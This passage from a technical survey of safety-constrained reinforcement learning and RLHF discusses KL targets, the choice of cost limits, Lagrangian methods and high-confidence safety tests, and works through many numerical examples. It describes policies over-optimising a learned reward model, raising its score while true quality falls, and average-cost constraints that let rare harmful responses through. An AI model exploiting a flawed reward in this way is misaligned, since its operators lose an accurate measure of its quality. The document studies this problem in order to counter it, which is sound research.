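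A designer could save versions of the policy at several divergences during one run and have people compare them with the reference. In principle, two versions are enough to solve for a and b. Suppose the gain is 1.00 at 1 nat and 1.31 at 4 nats. Then a is 1, b is about 0.50, and the best divergence is about 7.5 nats. If the second measurement were 5% too low, the estimate would be 5.3 nats, and if it were 5% too high, 11.5 nats. By the formula above, either target would still keep about 97% of the largest gain. The calculation can therefore find roughly the right divergence, provided the curve has the assumed shape.

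The formula's shape is an empirical choice, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it probably fails near zero, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in D fitted about as well. Two curves that agree on the measured range can peak at different points.

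A good target also depends on the training method, so a target that works for one method is a poor guide for another. Best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, has a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs much more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise.

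"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports a result that supports choosing a target divergence instead of a coefficient. When the KL penalty was varied, the gold score depended only on the divergence the policy had reached, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The paper notes that this may depend on other settings. If it holds generally, a controller that reaches 7 nats by adjusting β gives no better quality than a run without a penalty that stops at 7 nats.

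### What later work adds to the KL target

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the KL budget should grow with the amount of preference data. Their model treats the true quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a policy with a budget of K nats, they show that for every positive t

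gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a maximum gain of σ√(2K).

The data impose a separate ceiling. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and only a fraction p of these are relevant to a given prompt. The policy has no information about the quality of any other response, so it can do no better on average than pick the best of roughly 2pM known ones. The same method gives a ceiling of σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). Combining the two,

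gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Increasing the divergence beyond about ln(1 + 2pM) nats cannot raise this bound. If every response is relevant to every prompt (p = 1), the threshold is 7.1 nats for M = 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for M = 300,000. Each tenfold increase in comparisons raises the threshold by only about 2.3 nats.

The theory predicts this growth better than it predicts the threshold's actual value. If p is 0.001, the threshold for 300,000 comparisons falls from 13.3 to 6.4 nats, and p is hard to measure for a real dataset. The policy that Aouad and colleagues construct to show that the bound is nearly achievable stops improving at about half the threshold. Their model also assumes perfect use of the data, so quality levels off instead of falling. The model can therefore show where further movement stops helping, but not where a flawed reward model starts to do harm.

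In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the true scores, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest model, a line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gain achieved, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These fits concern the height of the peak, so they support the recommended budget only indirectly. The experiments also used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses instead of training policies with reinforcement learning, which uses up divergence faster.

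Other recent results suggest that a target chosen for one model may not suit another. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found no such regularity with a method that rewards randomness and has no reference penalty. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model showed severe over-optimisation at divergences that caused no immediate collapse in the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter versions.

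In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) chose a budget by measuring how far later fine-tuning might move a safety-trained model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models (3 to 32 billion parameters) and a Mistral model on school mathematics, using a range of learning rates and one or two passes through the data. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the models moved away from their starting points. Helpfulness dropped consistently at around 0.3 nats per token, so they used that as their main budget.

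This figure comes from a different kind of training and is measured per token. Over a 200-token response, 0.3 nats per token adds up to 60 nats, about eight times the 7.4 nats in the example above. A KL target is therefore hard to interpret without its unit, the typical response length and the training method.

### When a limit is easier to choose than a weight

The main argument for limits, given in Section 1, is that they are in the units of the cost. This is most useful when the limit comes from outside the training run. A motor's specification gives a maximum torque, the law may set a speed limit, and the collision rate of human drivers provides a standard for a self-driving car. The designer can state such limits before training and check them afterwards without knowing anything about the reward.

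In Spoor and colleagues' experiments, a chosen cost was harder to reach with a fixed multiplier than with one adapted to a limit. Even with gradient rescaling, which should bring the multipliers close to 1, the best fixed values ranged from 0.07 for Hopper at a limit of 400 to 7.95 for Button at a limit of 10. The fixed multipliers still gave unpredictable results after 250 preparatory runs per task. The one chosen for a cost of 25 on Circle produced a cost of 4.8. On Walker2d at a limit of 400, the standard deviation of the cost across seeds was 319 with a fixed multiplier, 59 with dual ascent and 25 with PID.

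A meaningful limit can still be a bad choice, because its units don't show how much return the agent will lose by meeting it. A limit of ten unsafe steps per episode is easy to understand, but on Button, dual ascent achieved a return of only 0.5 under it. A designer who sees this and loosens the limit to 25 is trading safety for return, much as someone choosing a penalty weight would, but now has to defend a specific number of unsafe steps.

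The argument for limits is much weaker for learned scores. Du and colleagues tried four limits on the average score from a cost model, using their constrained version of DPO (Section 5). Separate reward and cost models then scored the results, and higher is better in both columns.

| Cost limit | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.5 | −12.3 |
| 1.495 | −3.0 | −10.0 |
| 1.5 | −4.5 | −4.3 |
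| 1.6 | −5.6 | 1.7 |

They chose a limit of 1.495 as a good compromise. The difference between 1.495 and 1.5 has no meaning in terms of real-world harm, yet it changed helpfulness by 5.7 points. They chose the limit the same way people choose a weight, by trying several values and comparing the results. They made this comparison on the test set used for their main results, which makes the chosen setting look better than it would on new prompts.

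The size of the jump may be partly chance, since each run had only 20 training steps and one cost model enforced the limit while another scored the results. The numbers also fit poorly with the paper's main comparison, which puts the adaptive version ahead of the version with λ fixed at 3. On the same test set and with the same scoring models, the fixed version scored 10.6 for harmlessness and 0.1 for helpfulness, better on both than the adaptive version at its chosen limit. The sweep is reliable evidence only that looser limits increase helpfulness and reduce harmlessness.

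Safety labels make a learned limit somewhat easier to interpret because they give a cost of zero a meaning, as in Safe RLHF. But Dai and colleagues still had to lower the limit by hand, and an average learned cost of zero need not correspond to the intended level of safety. When Li and colleagues trained robots on costs learned from rankings and labels, the baseline's average learned cost on Button was close to zero, as intended, but its true cost was 51, above the limit of 40.

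One solution is to state the requirement as a rate, such as at most 2% of responses judged unsafe by human labellers, and to use the learned score only to reach it. The designer trains with a provisional limit on the score, has the labellers judge a sample of the new policy's responses, and tightens the limit if they judge more than 2% unsafe. They have to label a new sample after each round of training, because the same average score can correspond to a different unsafe share once the policy has changed.

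KL targets are no easier to choose than KL coefficients. No law or specification gives an acceptable number of nats, and the best value depends on how quality changes with KL, which nobody has measured in advance. Once someone has found a good target, it still works if the reward is rescaled, and it makes runs easier to compare. A new reward model, a different training method or much longer responses are reasons to repeat the measurement.

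## Methods that set or move the limit

An algorithm cannot choose the limit d from return alone, because the highest available return, V(d), never falls as d rises. A rule that maximised return would always choose the loosest limit. For the delivery robot, that is any limit of 10 or more, where the constraint has no effect. Methods that set or move the limit therefore need other information, such as an outside measure of quality, a stated penalty for loosening the limit, or people's judgements of which runs were safe. Some methods postpone the choice until after training. ADRC's tightening schedule in Section 3 fits none of these groups, because it only moves a temporary limit towards a final one that a person has already chosen.

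### Limits from an outside measure of quality

A policy can keep raising a reward model's score after true quality has begun to fall, as the curves in Section 6 showed. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call this turning point the proxy point and use it as the limit in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. Their method is for rewards that combine several reward models. With fixed weights, training cannot stop raising one score while still raising another. Stopping the whole run early doesn't help either if the scores reach their proxy points at different times.

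They tested the idea by training GPT-2 on DailyDialog, a collection of conversations, to write the next turn. One reward, METEOR, measures how closely the wording matches the original reply. The other is 1 if a classifier assigns the generated and original replies the same intent, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise. Instead of human ratings, they used an evaluation score that averaged three measures of overlap with the original text and three measures of diversity. They chose these measures so that the score would rise and then fall during training on either reward, and they say they were not trying to model human preferences.

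To find the proxy points, Moskovitz and colleagues trained five policies on each reward alone, without a KL penalty. The evaluation score peaked at a certain value of each reward. Because the two rewards are correlated, the team also used the data from all ten runs to fit a surface giving the evaluation score as a function of both rewards, and took its highest point. This point differed from the pair of separate peaks, and limits based on it produced better policies.

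Training then reverses the usual roles of reward and KL divergence. The policy minimises its divergence from the starting model, subject to constraints on the two rewards. In one version, each reward must be at least its proxy point. In a second, each must equal its proxy point, and a multiplier can become negative, which pushes a reward back down after it has passed that point. A third version maximises the weighted rewards but caps each at its proxy point.

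The first two versions had higher evaluation scores than ordinary PPO, even though PPO used the best weights from ten trial runs. The exact version was slightly better at the end, possibly because the intent score in the "at least" version kept rising past its limit. The capped version did worse, and its multipliers oscillated.

Raising or lowering both limits by 10% reduced the final evaluation score. With lower limits, the policy improved faster at first but levelled off sooner. With higher limits, training kept optimizing the rewards past the point where they were useful and put little weight on the policy's divergence. A 10% change is large here, though, because the intent limit was 0.48 and the plotted curve used to locate the intent peak covers only about 0.44 to 0.50.

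Ten preliminary runs take a lot of compute, so Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the limits within a single run. They used Nelder–Mead, a search method that uses only the evaluation score at each candidate, not derivatives. With two limits, it keeps three candidate pairs and tries to replace the worst by reflecting it through the midpoint of the other two. Suppose the pairs of intent and METEOR limits are (0.42, 0.16), (0.46, 0.18) and (0.44, 0.20), and the first has the worst score. The midpoint of the other two is (0.45, 0.19), so the next candidate is (0.48, 0.22). The method trains the policy towards this pair and measures the evaluation score there. Depending on the score, it keeps the new pair, tries a longer step in the same direction, or tries a shorter one.

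This search reached a high evaluation score in 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten preliminary runs and a final one. In one example it settled on a local peak of the fitted surface, while other runs found the global peak. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the policy can reach only a small range of pairs, so the three starting candidates may already include a good one. They placed those candidates near the starting model's scores because the search otherwise proposed pairs that no policy could reach.

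In this method, a person supplies the quality measure instead of choosing the limits, and the search needs a new measurement for nearly every candidate. With human raters, training would have to pause several times to collect ratings. The same evaluation score was used to set the limits and judge the results, so the gains might be smaller under a different measure of quality.

### A replication with a learned reward

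Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, repeated the exact version with larger models as a baseline for their own method. The policy was Alpaca-7B, and a single learned reward model with 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters replaced the two rewards. An 8-billion-parameter "gold" model stood in for human judgement. They located the proxy point in several runs without a KL penalty and used the most conservative value.

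Dai and colleagues also had to change how the multiplier worked. The original method passes a raw multiplier through tanh, which keeps the resulting weight between −1 and 1. Their large batches meant relatively few updates per run, and the weight stayed high for too long after the policy had met the constraint. This happened because tanh flattens at large values, so lowering the raw multiplier from 3 to 1 only reduces the weight from 0.995 to 0.76. In the original algorithm the gradient also passes through tanh, so the raw multiplier moves only about 1% as fast at 3 as it does at zero. Their version clips the multiplier itself to between −1 and 1, so the weight starts to fall at the next update.

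With this change, the loop held the reward model's score near the limit, but the gold score kept changing and response lengths varied unpredictably. Policies of very different quality can have the same reward-model score, so training can move between them without breaking the constraint. Dai and colleagues conclude that the reward model's score alone may not show where over-optimisation begins. They had less reason to tune this baseline than their own method, so its settings may partly explain the instability, but even with better tuning, policies with the same score could differ in quality.

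Their own method limits which tokens the policy uses instead of how high the score may rise. It estimates each token's probability under the reward model's training data and assigns a very low value to any token with a probability below 0.0001. The reward models agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons when responses contained no such tokens, but on only 58% to 62% when responses contained them. The method had the highest gold scores with all three sizes of reward model. A person still sets the cutoff and the low value, but can do so without knowing in advance the score at which quality peaks.

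### Limits from training performance

Meta SAC-Lag, a 2024 version of soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier, tunes its safety threshold with meta-gradients. A meta-gradient measures how a small change in a training setting would affect the policy after its next update. The algorithm updates the policy under the current threshold, scores the new policy on an outer objective, and moves the threshold in the direction that improves the score.

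The outer objective determines where the limit ends up. If the objective is return alone, its slope with respect to the limit is λ (Section 1), so the limit loosens until it no longer binds. If the objective is to minimise cost alone, the limit always tightens.

Only an outer objective that counts both return and cost can settle on an intermediate limit. Suppose the objective is return minus w times cost. When the limit binds, cost rises one for one with it, so the objective's slope with respect to the limit is λ − w, and the limit stops moving where λ = w. For the delivery robot, w = 2 gives a limit of 6 and w = 1 gives a limit of 8. Using the current multiplier as w would not help, because the slope would then be zero at every binding limit.

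The weight w sets how much return to trade for lower cost, just as a fixed penalty does, and it depends on the scale of the reward in the same way. An outer objective can avoid this by penalising cost only above a certain level, but that level is itself a limit that someone has to choose. Tuning a threshold from training performance can therefore reduce the number of trial runs, but a person still has to decide how much return to give up for safety.

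### Limits from a price of relaxation

Resilient constrained learning, which researchers introduced in 2023 and soon extended to reinforcement learning, makes this exchange rate explicit. A person supplies a starting limit d and a function h(u), the price of loosening it by u. The problem becomes:

maximise J(π) − h(u) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d + u

Loosening the limit slightly increases the return by λ per unit and the penalty h(u) by h′(u) per unit. The best relaxation u is where λ equals h′(u). An algorithm can find it by raising u while λ is above h′(u) and lowering u while λ is below it, alongside the usual updates to the policy and the multiplier.

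For the delivery robot, let the starting limit be 6 and the price be u²/2, so h′(u) = u. The multiplier under a limit of 6 + u is 5 − (6 + u)/2, or 2 − u/2. Setting this equal to u gives u = 4/3. The limit moves from 6 to about 7.33, and the multiplier falls from 2 to 4/3. The reward rises by 2.22, from 21 to 23.22, while the relaxation costs 0.89. Other prices give other limits:

| Price h(u) | Relaxation u | New limit | λ | Reward |
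|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2u² | 0.44 | 6.44 | 1.78 | 21.8 |
| u²/2 | 1.33 | 7.33 | 1.33 | 23.2 |
| u²/8 | 2.67 | 8.67 | 0.67 | 24.6 |

With several constraints, the ones that reduce return the most loosen the most, assuming the penalty for loosening is the same for each. This is useful when nobody knows beforehand which requirements will conflict with the task.

The method also keeps the multiplier finite when no policy can meet the limit. In Section 2, such a limit made the multiplier grow for as long as training continued. If the lowest achievable cost is 5 above the limit, the relaxation u must be at least 5, and with a penalty of u²/2 the multiplier settles at u. The policy still exceeds the original limit by u.

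However, the final limit depends on the units of the reward, unlike a limit that a person fixes directly. If the robot's rewards double, the multiplier under a limit of 6 + u becomes 4 − u, so the relaxation rises to 2 and the limit to 8.

The relaxation is equivalent to maximising return minus a penalty h(violation), because the best u for a given policy is the amount by which its cost exceeds d. If h is linear, this is the one-sided penalty of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* in Section 5, and if h(u) = u²/2, the penalty is quadratic. Unlike a sufficiently steep linear penalty, a quadratic one always allows some violation if the limit binds, because its slope is zero at u = 0.

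### Limits from human labels

People may be able to recognise an unsafe run even if they can't state a cost function or a limit. In Li and colleagues' robot experiments from Section 6, the learning algorithm isn't given the true cost or the limit. It learns them from comparisons and safety labels, as in Safe RLHF, so the learned limit is always zero.

As Section 6 described, a baseline that learned costs this way exceeded the true limits. Li and colleagues attribute this to rare runs with very high costs. Such runs are typical of robot tasks because one collision often leads to others. A label marks the run as unsafe but doesn't record how unsafe it was. Suppose four runs cost 10 each and a fifth costs 70. Their average is 22, which exceeds a limit of 20. If the cost model gives the safe runs −1 and the unsafe one 3.5, the learned average is −0.1, and the constraint appears to hold.

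The proposed remedy is a "dead zone" that pushes the scores of unsafe runs further above zero. For an unsafe run with learned cost C, it changes Safe RLHF's loss term from −ln σ(C) to −ln σ(C − δ), where δ is the width of the dead zone. If this raises the unsafe run's score from 3.5 to 4.5, the learned average becomes 0.1, and the loop correctly detects a violation. During policy training, people label additional runs, and the algorithm adjusts δ so that the share of runs it predicts to be unsafe matches the share people labelled unsafe.

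The table shows average returns, with average true costs in brackets. All three methods use a Lagrange multiplier, but only the first has access to the true cost and limit.

| Task | True limit | True costs known | Costs learned as in Safe RLHF | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 23.5 (20.7) | 24.3 (27.0) | 23.4 (18.5) |
| Push | 35 | 4.8 (36.2) | 4.1 (41.9) | 3.2 (34.9) |
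| Button | 40 | 9.0 (38.3) | 9.0 (50.8) | 8.7 (37.5) |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 (4.8) | 2,494 (5.6) | 2,367 (4.7) |

The new method met every limit but gave up a little return on Goal and Button and more on Push. Part of its advantage comes from another change, a loss term that encourages the cost model to give different runs clearly different scores. Without this term, the return on Goal was 20.7 at almost the same cost.

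The labels collected during policy training also mattered. When the cost model learned only from runs collected beforehand, the true cost was 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push, both over the limit. The dead zone has to be chosen at the start. A value of 1 worked best and 2 made the policy too cautious, but this comparison relied on true costs that would be unavailable outside a simulator. The method also assumes that every label is correct.

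*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) uses even less information. People only accept or reject whole runs, or the part of a run up to some point. A neural network gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors so far is the predicted probability that the run is still acceptable. If three steps have factors of 1, 0.98 and 0.2, this probability is about 0.2, and the third step causes most of the drop. Taking −ln of each factor gives costs of 0, 0.02 and 1.61, and an ordinary Lagrangian method can constrain their sum.

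A person still chooses what share of runs should be acceptable. Low and colleagues chose 90%, which the method converts to a limit of −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, on the average learned cost. Like the rates recommended in Section 6, this percentage means the same thing in every task.

The requirement is stricter than 90%, though, because the average of a logarithm is never higher than the logarithm of the average. Suppose the network gives good runs a probability close to 1 and bad runs a probability of 0.01. Each bad run then has a learned cost of 4.6, so the limit of 0.105 allows only about 2.3% bad runs, not 10%. Low and colleagues expect this gap to shrink during training as the predictions become more stable. It does shrink if nearly all runs become acceptable, but it grows if the network separates good and bad runs more confidently.

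TraCeS was tested with labels generated from a simulator's true cost, with runs above 25 labelled as rejected. It kept the average cost below 25 on all eight tasks in the main comparison, while a simpler network that was also given neither the cost nor the limit did so on three. TraCeS used about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled runs per task, compared with 6,000 or 12,000 for the simpler network. It needs fewer labels partly because it requests labels for the runs where its own cost estimate is least certain.

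Not knowing the cost sometimes reduced the reward considerably. On HalfCheetah, TraCeS had a reward of 2,373, compared with 3,008 for PPO with a multiplier and the true cost. On Walker2d, the rewards were 2,211 and 2,682. Providing several thousand labels is also a lot of work for people. In a small test, a person marked whether the HalfCheetah robot fell within 150 steps, which is much easier to see than most safety violations. With 100 labelled runs, TraCeS satisfied the constraint more often than two other methods that learned from labels.

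### Limits measured in the environment

Sometimes the environment determines the limit, and the agent can observe it only imperfectly. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car on unfamiliar roads, where the traffic rules, weather and visibility all affect what is safe. In the paper's model, the agent receives a noisy sample of the limit at every step, along with the reward and the cost. It averages recent samples to estimate the limit, then uses the estimate to update its policy and multiplier.

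Their algorithm adds or subtracts a margin for uncertainty. For a cost limit, the pessimistic version subtracts the margin, which reduces violations, and the optimistic version adds it, which gives the policy more freedom to earn reward. The margin is

min(H, H√(4 ln(mSAHT/p) / N))

where H is the number of steps in an episode, N is the number of recent visits to the same state and action, m is the number of constraints, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, T is the number of episodes, and p is the allowed probability of error. In both versions, the total shortfall in reward and the total violation grow at most in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The average violation per episode therefore shrinks roughly tenfold when training runs a hundred times as long.

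These margins can be wide. With one constraint, 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, 100,000 episodes and a 5% chance of error, the margin is 9.1 after 100 visits and 0.91 after 10,000. The limit can only be between 0 and 10, so the pessimistic version may leave no feasible policy early in training. The proof for that version assumes some policy meets even the pessimistic limit with room to spare. Zuo and He also suggest blending the two versions using a number between 0 and 1, which someone must choose.

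Averaging only a fixed fraction of the most recent episodes lets the estimate follow a changing limit, but the agent adapts more slowly as training goes on because the window grows. If the window covers the latest half of all episodes, samples from before a change at episode 1,000 are gone by episode 2,000, while samples from before a change at episode 100,000 remain until episode 200,000. The method also needs a signal from the environment that gives the limit, such as a speed sign for a car. No comparable signal gives an acceptable rate of harmful chatbot responses.

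### Choosing the limit after training

A policy can also take the limit as an input. Yao and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as constraint-conditioned policy optimisation. The policy trains with several limits and learns to act under each, so the person who deploys it can set the limit and change it later without retraining.

Suppose a network is trained on the delivery robot's best speeds at two limits, with a speed of 2 at a limit of 4 and a speed of 4 at a limit of 8. Linear interpolation gives the correct speed of 3 at a limit of 6. Extending the same line to a limit of 12 gives a speed of 6, but the best speed is 5 because the constraint stops binding at a limit of 10. In more complex tasks, the best behaviour may change abruptly between two trained limits, so each limit that matters needs its own test. The designer must also choose the range of limits for training, and the policy needs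 the capacity to represent many trade-offs at once.

For language models, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the model's weights unchanged and apply the constraint when it generates text. Their method, LARA, starts from the Safe RLHF problem and, like the one-shot methods in Section 5, finds λ using only the reference model's responses. It samples several responses to each of a small set of prompts and scores them for reward and cost. For any candidate λ, it applies the formula for the best policy, reweighting the samples in proportion to

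exp((reward − λ × cost) / β)

and computes their average cost. This average never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the λ that meets the limit.

In Section 5's example, β was 0.1 and the reference policy was equally likely to choose a reply with reward 2 and cost 1 or a reply with reward 0 and cost 0. A cost limit of 0.2 required λ = 2.14. A limit of 0.05 requires λ = 2.29, and a limit of 0.4 requires λ = 2.04. The same samples work for all three limits, so trying a new limit requires only another search for λ.

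LARA then passes reward minus λ times cost to an existing method for steering the output, either best-of-n sampling or a token-level method, which adjusts the probability of each token during generation. Chittepu and colleagues describe λ as a heuristic for token-level methods, because these do not sample from the policy in the formula. They report a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness with both kinds of method. Best-of-n sampling worked best and came close to models fine-tuned directly on preference data.

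They also state that λ keeps its exact meaning with best-of-n sampling, but the two-reply example shows that this is not true for every n. With a limit of 0.6, the search gives λ = 1.96, so the costly reply has a combined score of 0.04 and the harmless reply has 0. Best-of-4 sampling therefore picks the costly reply whenever it appears among the four samples. This happens 94% of the time, so the average cost is 0.94, well over the limit. With a limit of 0.2, the harmless reply has the higher score, and the average cost is 0.06. To meet a limit more closely, a designer would have to calibrate λ on the responses that best-of-n sampling selects. The calibration prompts should also resemble real use, because a λ chosen on mostly harmless requests may be too low for users who ask for something dangerous.

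## What a satisfied constraint guarantees

When a Lagrangian loop settles, the average measured cost is at or below the limit, but most people want more than that from a deployed policy. A good average can include a few very harmful outcomes, the loop may not single out the policy that solves the constrained problem, and the measured cost or reward may be a poor proxy for what people care about.

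### Averages and rare harm

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 responses, of which 990 have a cost of −4 and ten have a cost of +50. The average is −3.46, which meets the limit of −3 that Safe RLHF used in its later rounds. The loop even lowers λ, because the average is below the limit.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". They started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. More training under the average constraint did not make it safer. Their method replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging, so safe responses can't offset harmful ones. Training with this method reduced the number of unsafe responses. For the chatbot above, this average is 0.5 instead of −3.46. The fixed penalty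 in Section 5 takes the average first and then ignores negative values, so safe responses can still offset harmful ones, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge.

The limit on the new average is zero, and the average cannot be negative. No policy can bring it strictly below the limit, so Slater's condition fails. Under ordinary dual ascent, every unsafe response in a batch raises λ and nothing lowers it. A small positive limit would avoid this.

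Another option is to limit the share of bad cases. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, do this for models that may lose their safety training while learning a new task. They measure how far the log probability of each of 5,000 safe example responses has fallen since fine-tuning began, and allow at most 5% of these falls to exceed 0.1 nats. They prove that limiting the average fall to μ would allow a share of almost μ/0.1 to exceed 0.1 nats, so a limit of 0.05 would allow nearly half. This bound holds only if no example has a negative value. Safe RLHF's costs can be negative, so limiting their average does not bound the share of harmful responses.

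A count of bad cases changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace it with a smoother quantity that is never smaller:

average of max(0, 1 + 10(fall − 0.1)) ≤ 0.05

The expression inside the maximum simplifies to 10 × fall, so with these settings the method limits the average fall to 0.005 nats, counting increases in log probability as zero. This is close to Peng and colleagues' approach with a small positive limit, and it restricts both the number and the severity of failures. Among 1,000 examples, a single fall of 5 nats would be enough to bring the average to the limit.

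Entesari and Fazlyab report better results than existing defences on three tasks and three models, with harmful examples making up half of the main fine-tuning data. However, the constraint covers the probability the model assigns to stored safe responses, not the harmfulness of what it writes.

### A test on held-out prompts

The measured average is itself uncertain, because it comes from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF, which works in four steps:

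1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the policy with a Lagrange multiplier on a pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average. The multiple is larger for small samples and for high confidence levels.
3. Generate responses to the test prompts and calculate an upper bound on the true average cost, equal to the sample average plus t × (standard deviation) / √n. Here n is the number of test responses and t comes from Student's t-distribution.
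4. Return the policy if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

A person chooses the limit and an error probability δ. If δ is 0.1, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of returning a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit. This does not mean that at most 10% of responses are harmful. Because the test applies to the finished policy, it also covers the variation between training runs discussed in Section 6.

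The chatbot with ten very harmful responses per 1,000 would pass the test. Its costs have a standard deviation of about 5.4. With 4,000 test responses in the same proportions, the bound is −3.46 + 1.28 × 5.4/√4,000, or about −3.35, which is still below −3. The test shows with high confidence that the average cost is acceptable, but the problem is the few very harmful responses.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a limit of zero and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a policy over the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, this would happen about 4% of the time, so the trials support the guarantee. But every trained policy passed the test, so the trials show only that pessimistic training worked, and not whether the test would reject an unsafe policy.

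Another experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, but Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Each method was run only once per limit, and training with a safety margin alone, as in Section 6, might have produced the same difference. GPT-4o-mini compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts and judged HC-RLHF's less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

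The guarantee depends on the sample average following a normal distribution, which is doubtful when harm is very rare. If one response in 10,000 is catastrophic, a test set of 4,000 has a 67% chance of containing none, and the bound then doesn't reflect such responses. Chittepu and colleagues also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only a known range of costs. For costs between −4 and 50, this version would add 0.92 to the average instead of 0.11, and the example chatbot would fail.

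The guarantee also depends on users sending the same kinds of prompts as those in the test set, and it does not account for errors in the cost model's scores. HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without Safe RLHF's safety labels, so a cost of zero has no fixed meaning (see Section 5).

The same test would be more useful for a limit like the one suggested in Section 6, which caps the share of responses that human labellers judge unsafe. If labellers judged 40 out of 4,000 responses from the example chatbot unsafe, the upper bound on that share would be about 1.2%.

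### Constraining the distribution of costs

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst responses, reflects how severe the harm is, unlike the share of responses that are harmful. For the example chatbot, CVaR is 50 for the worst 1% of responses and 1.4 for the worst 10%. Somebody has to choose the percentage, although *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single policy to work at many percentages.

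Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of the reference policy. Their method, RAD, is based on first-order stochastic dominance. If one sorts both policies' costs from lowest to highest, the new policy should have the lower cost at every rank. Since this is hard to enforce directly, RAD adds up the improvements over all ranks and requires the total to reach a minimum κ:

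∫ max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ

Q(q) is the cost at rank q, with q running from 0 to 1. An ordinary multiplier enforces the constraint. Putting more weight on the highest ranks makes RAD focus on the worst responses, and the weights can be chosen to match CVaR.

The formula leaves out every rank where the new policy is worse. Suppose the reference always has a cost of 0, while the new policy has a cost of −12 in 99% of responses and +50 in the other 1%. The total improvement is 0.99 × 12, or about 11.9, which satisfies the κ of 10 used in the experiments. Even if RAD is restricted to the worst 10% of responses, the improvement is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the policy still passes although its worst responses are much more harmful than the reference's. The average cost of that worst 10% falls by only 5.8, which is less than κ. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if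 the new policy is no worse at any rank. They report that the ranks where it is worse typically almost disappear by the end of training.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter model and used the cost model to count safe responses.

| Method | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| RAD, all ranks weighted equally | 92% |
| RAD, weight around the 90th percentile | 88% |
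| RAD, weight on the worst 10% (CVaR) | 97% |

Four other weightings gave between 94% and 96%. Equal weights correspond to the average cost, so they brought no improvement over Safe RLHF, as expected. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but fewer unsafe responses, as a constraint on the worst cases should. Its helpfulness score from the reward model was also lower.

The evidence from outside the training data is weaker. GPT-4o-mini compared responses to HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. It rated the CVaR version better than Safe RLHF in 29% of cases and worse in 25%, a gap smaller than the variation between seeds. RAD also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from Safe RLHF, so the constraint may not explain all the differences.

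A constraint can also apply to each response separately, so that a safe answer to one user cannot offset a harmful answer to another. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) gives every response its own cost budget and tracks how much is left as the model writes. The remaining budget is part of the state, so the method can use it to choose the next words without a multiplier, though the costs still come from a cost model that can be wrong.

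Checking for rare failures after training takes many samples. If a model responds harmfully once in 100,000 times, 1,000 test responses have a 1% chance of including a failure, but a billion queries a day would produce about 10,000 failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed by altering the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, then correcting for the change. For example, if a response has a probability of 0.001 under the original model and 0.5 under the altered one, each occurrence counts as 0.002 of a failure. The estimate is still correct on average, and a few dozen samples are enough to see the failure.

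### When no fixed weight gives the right policy

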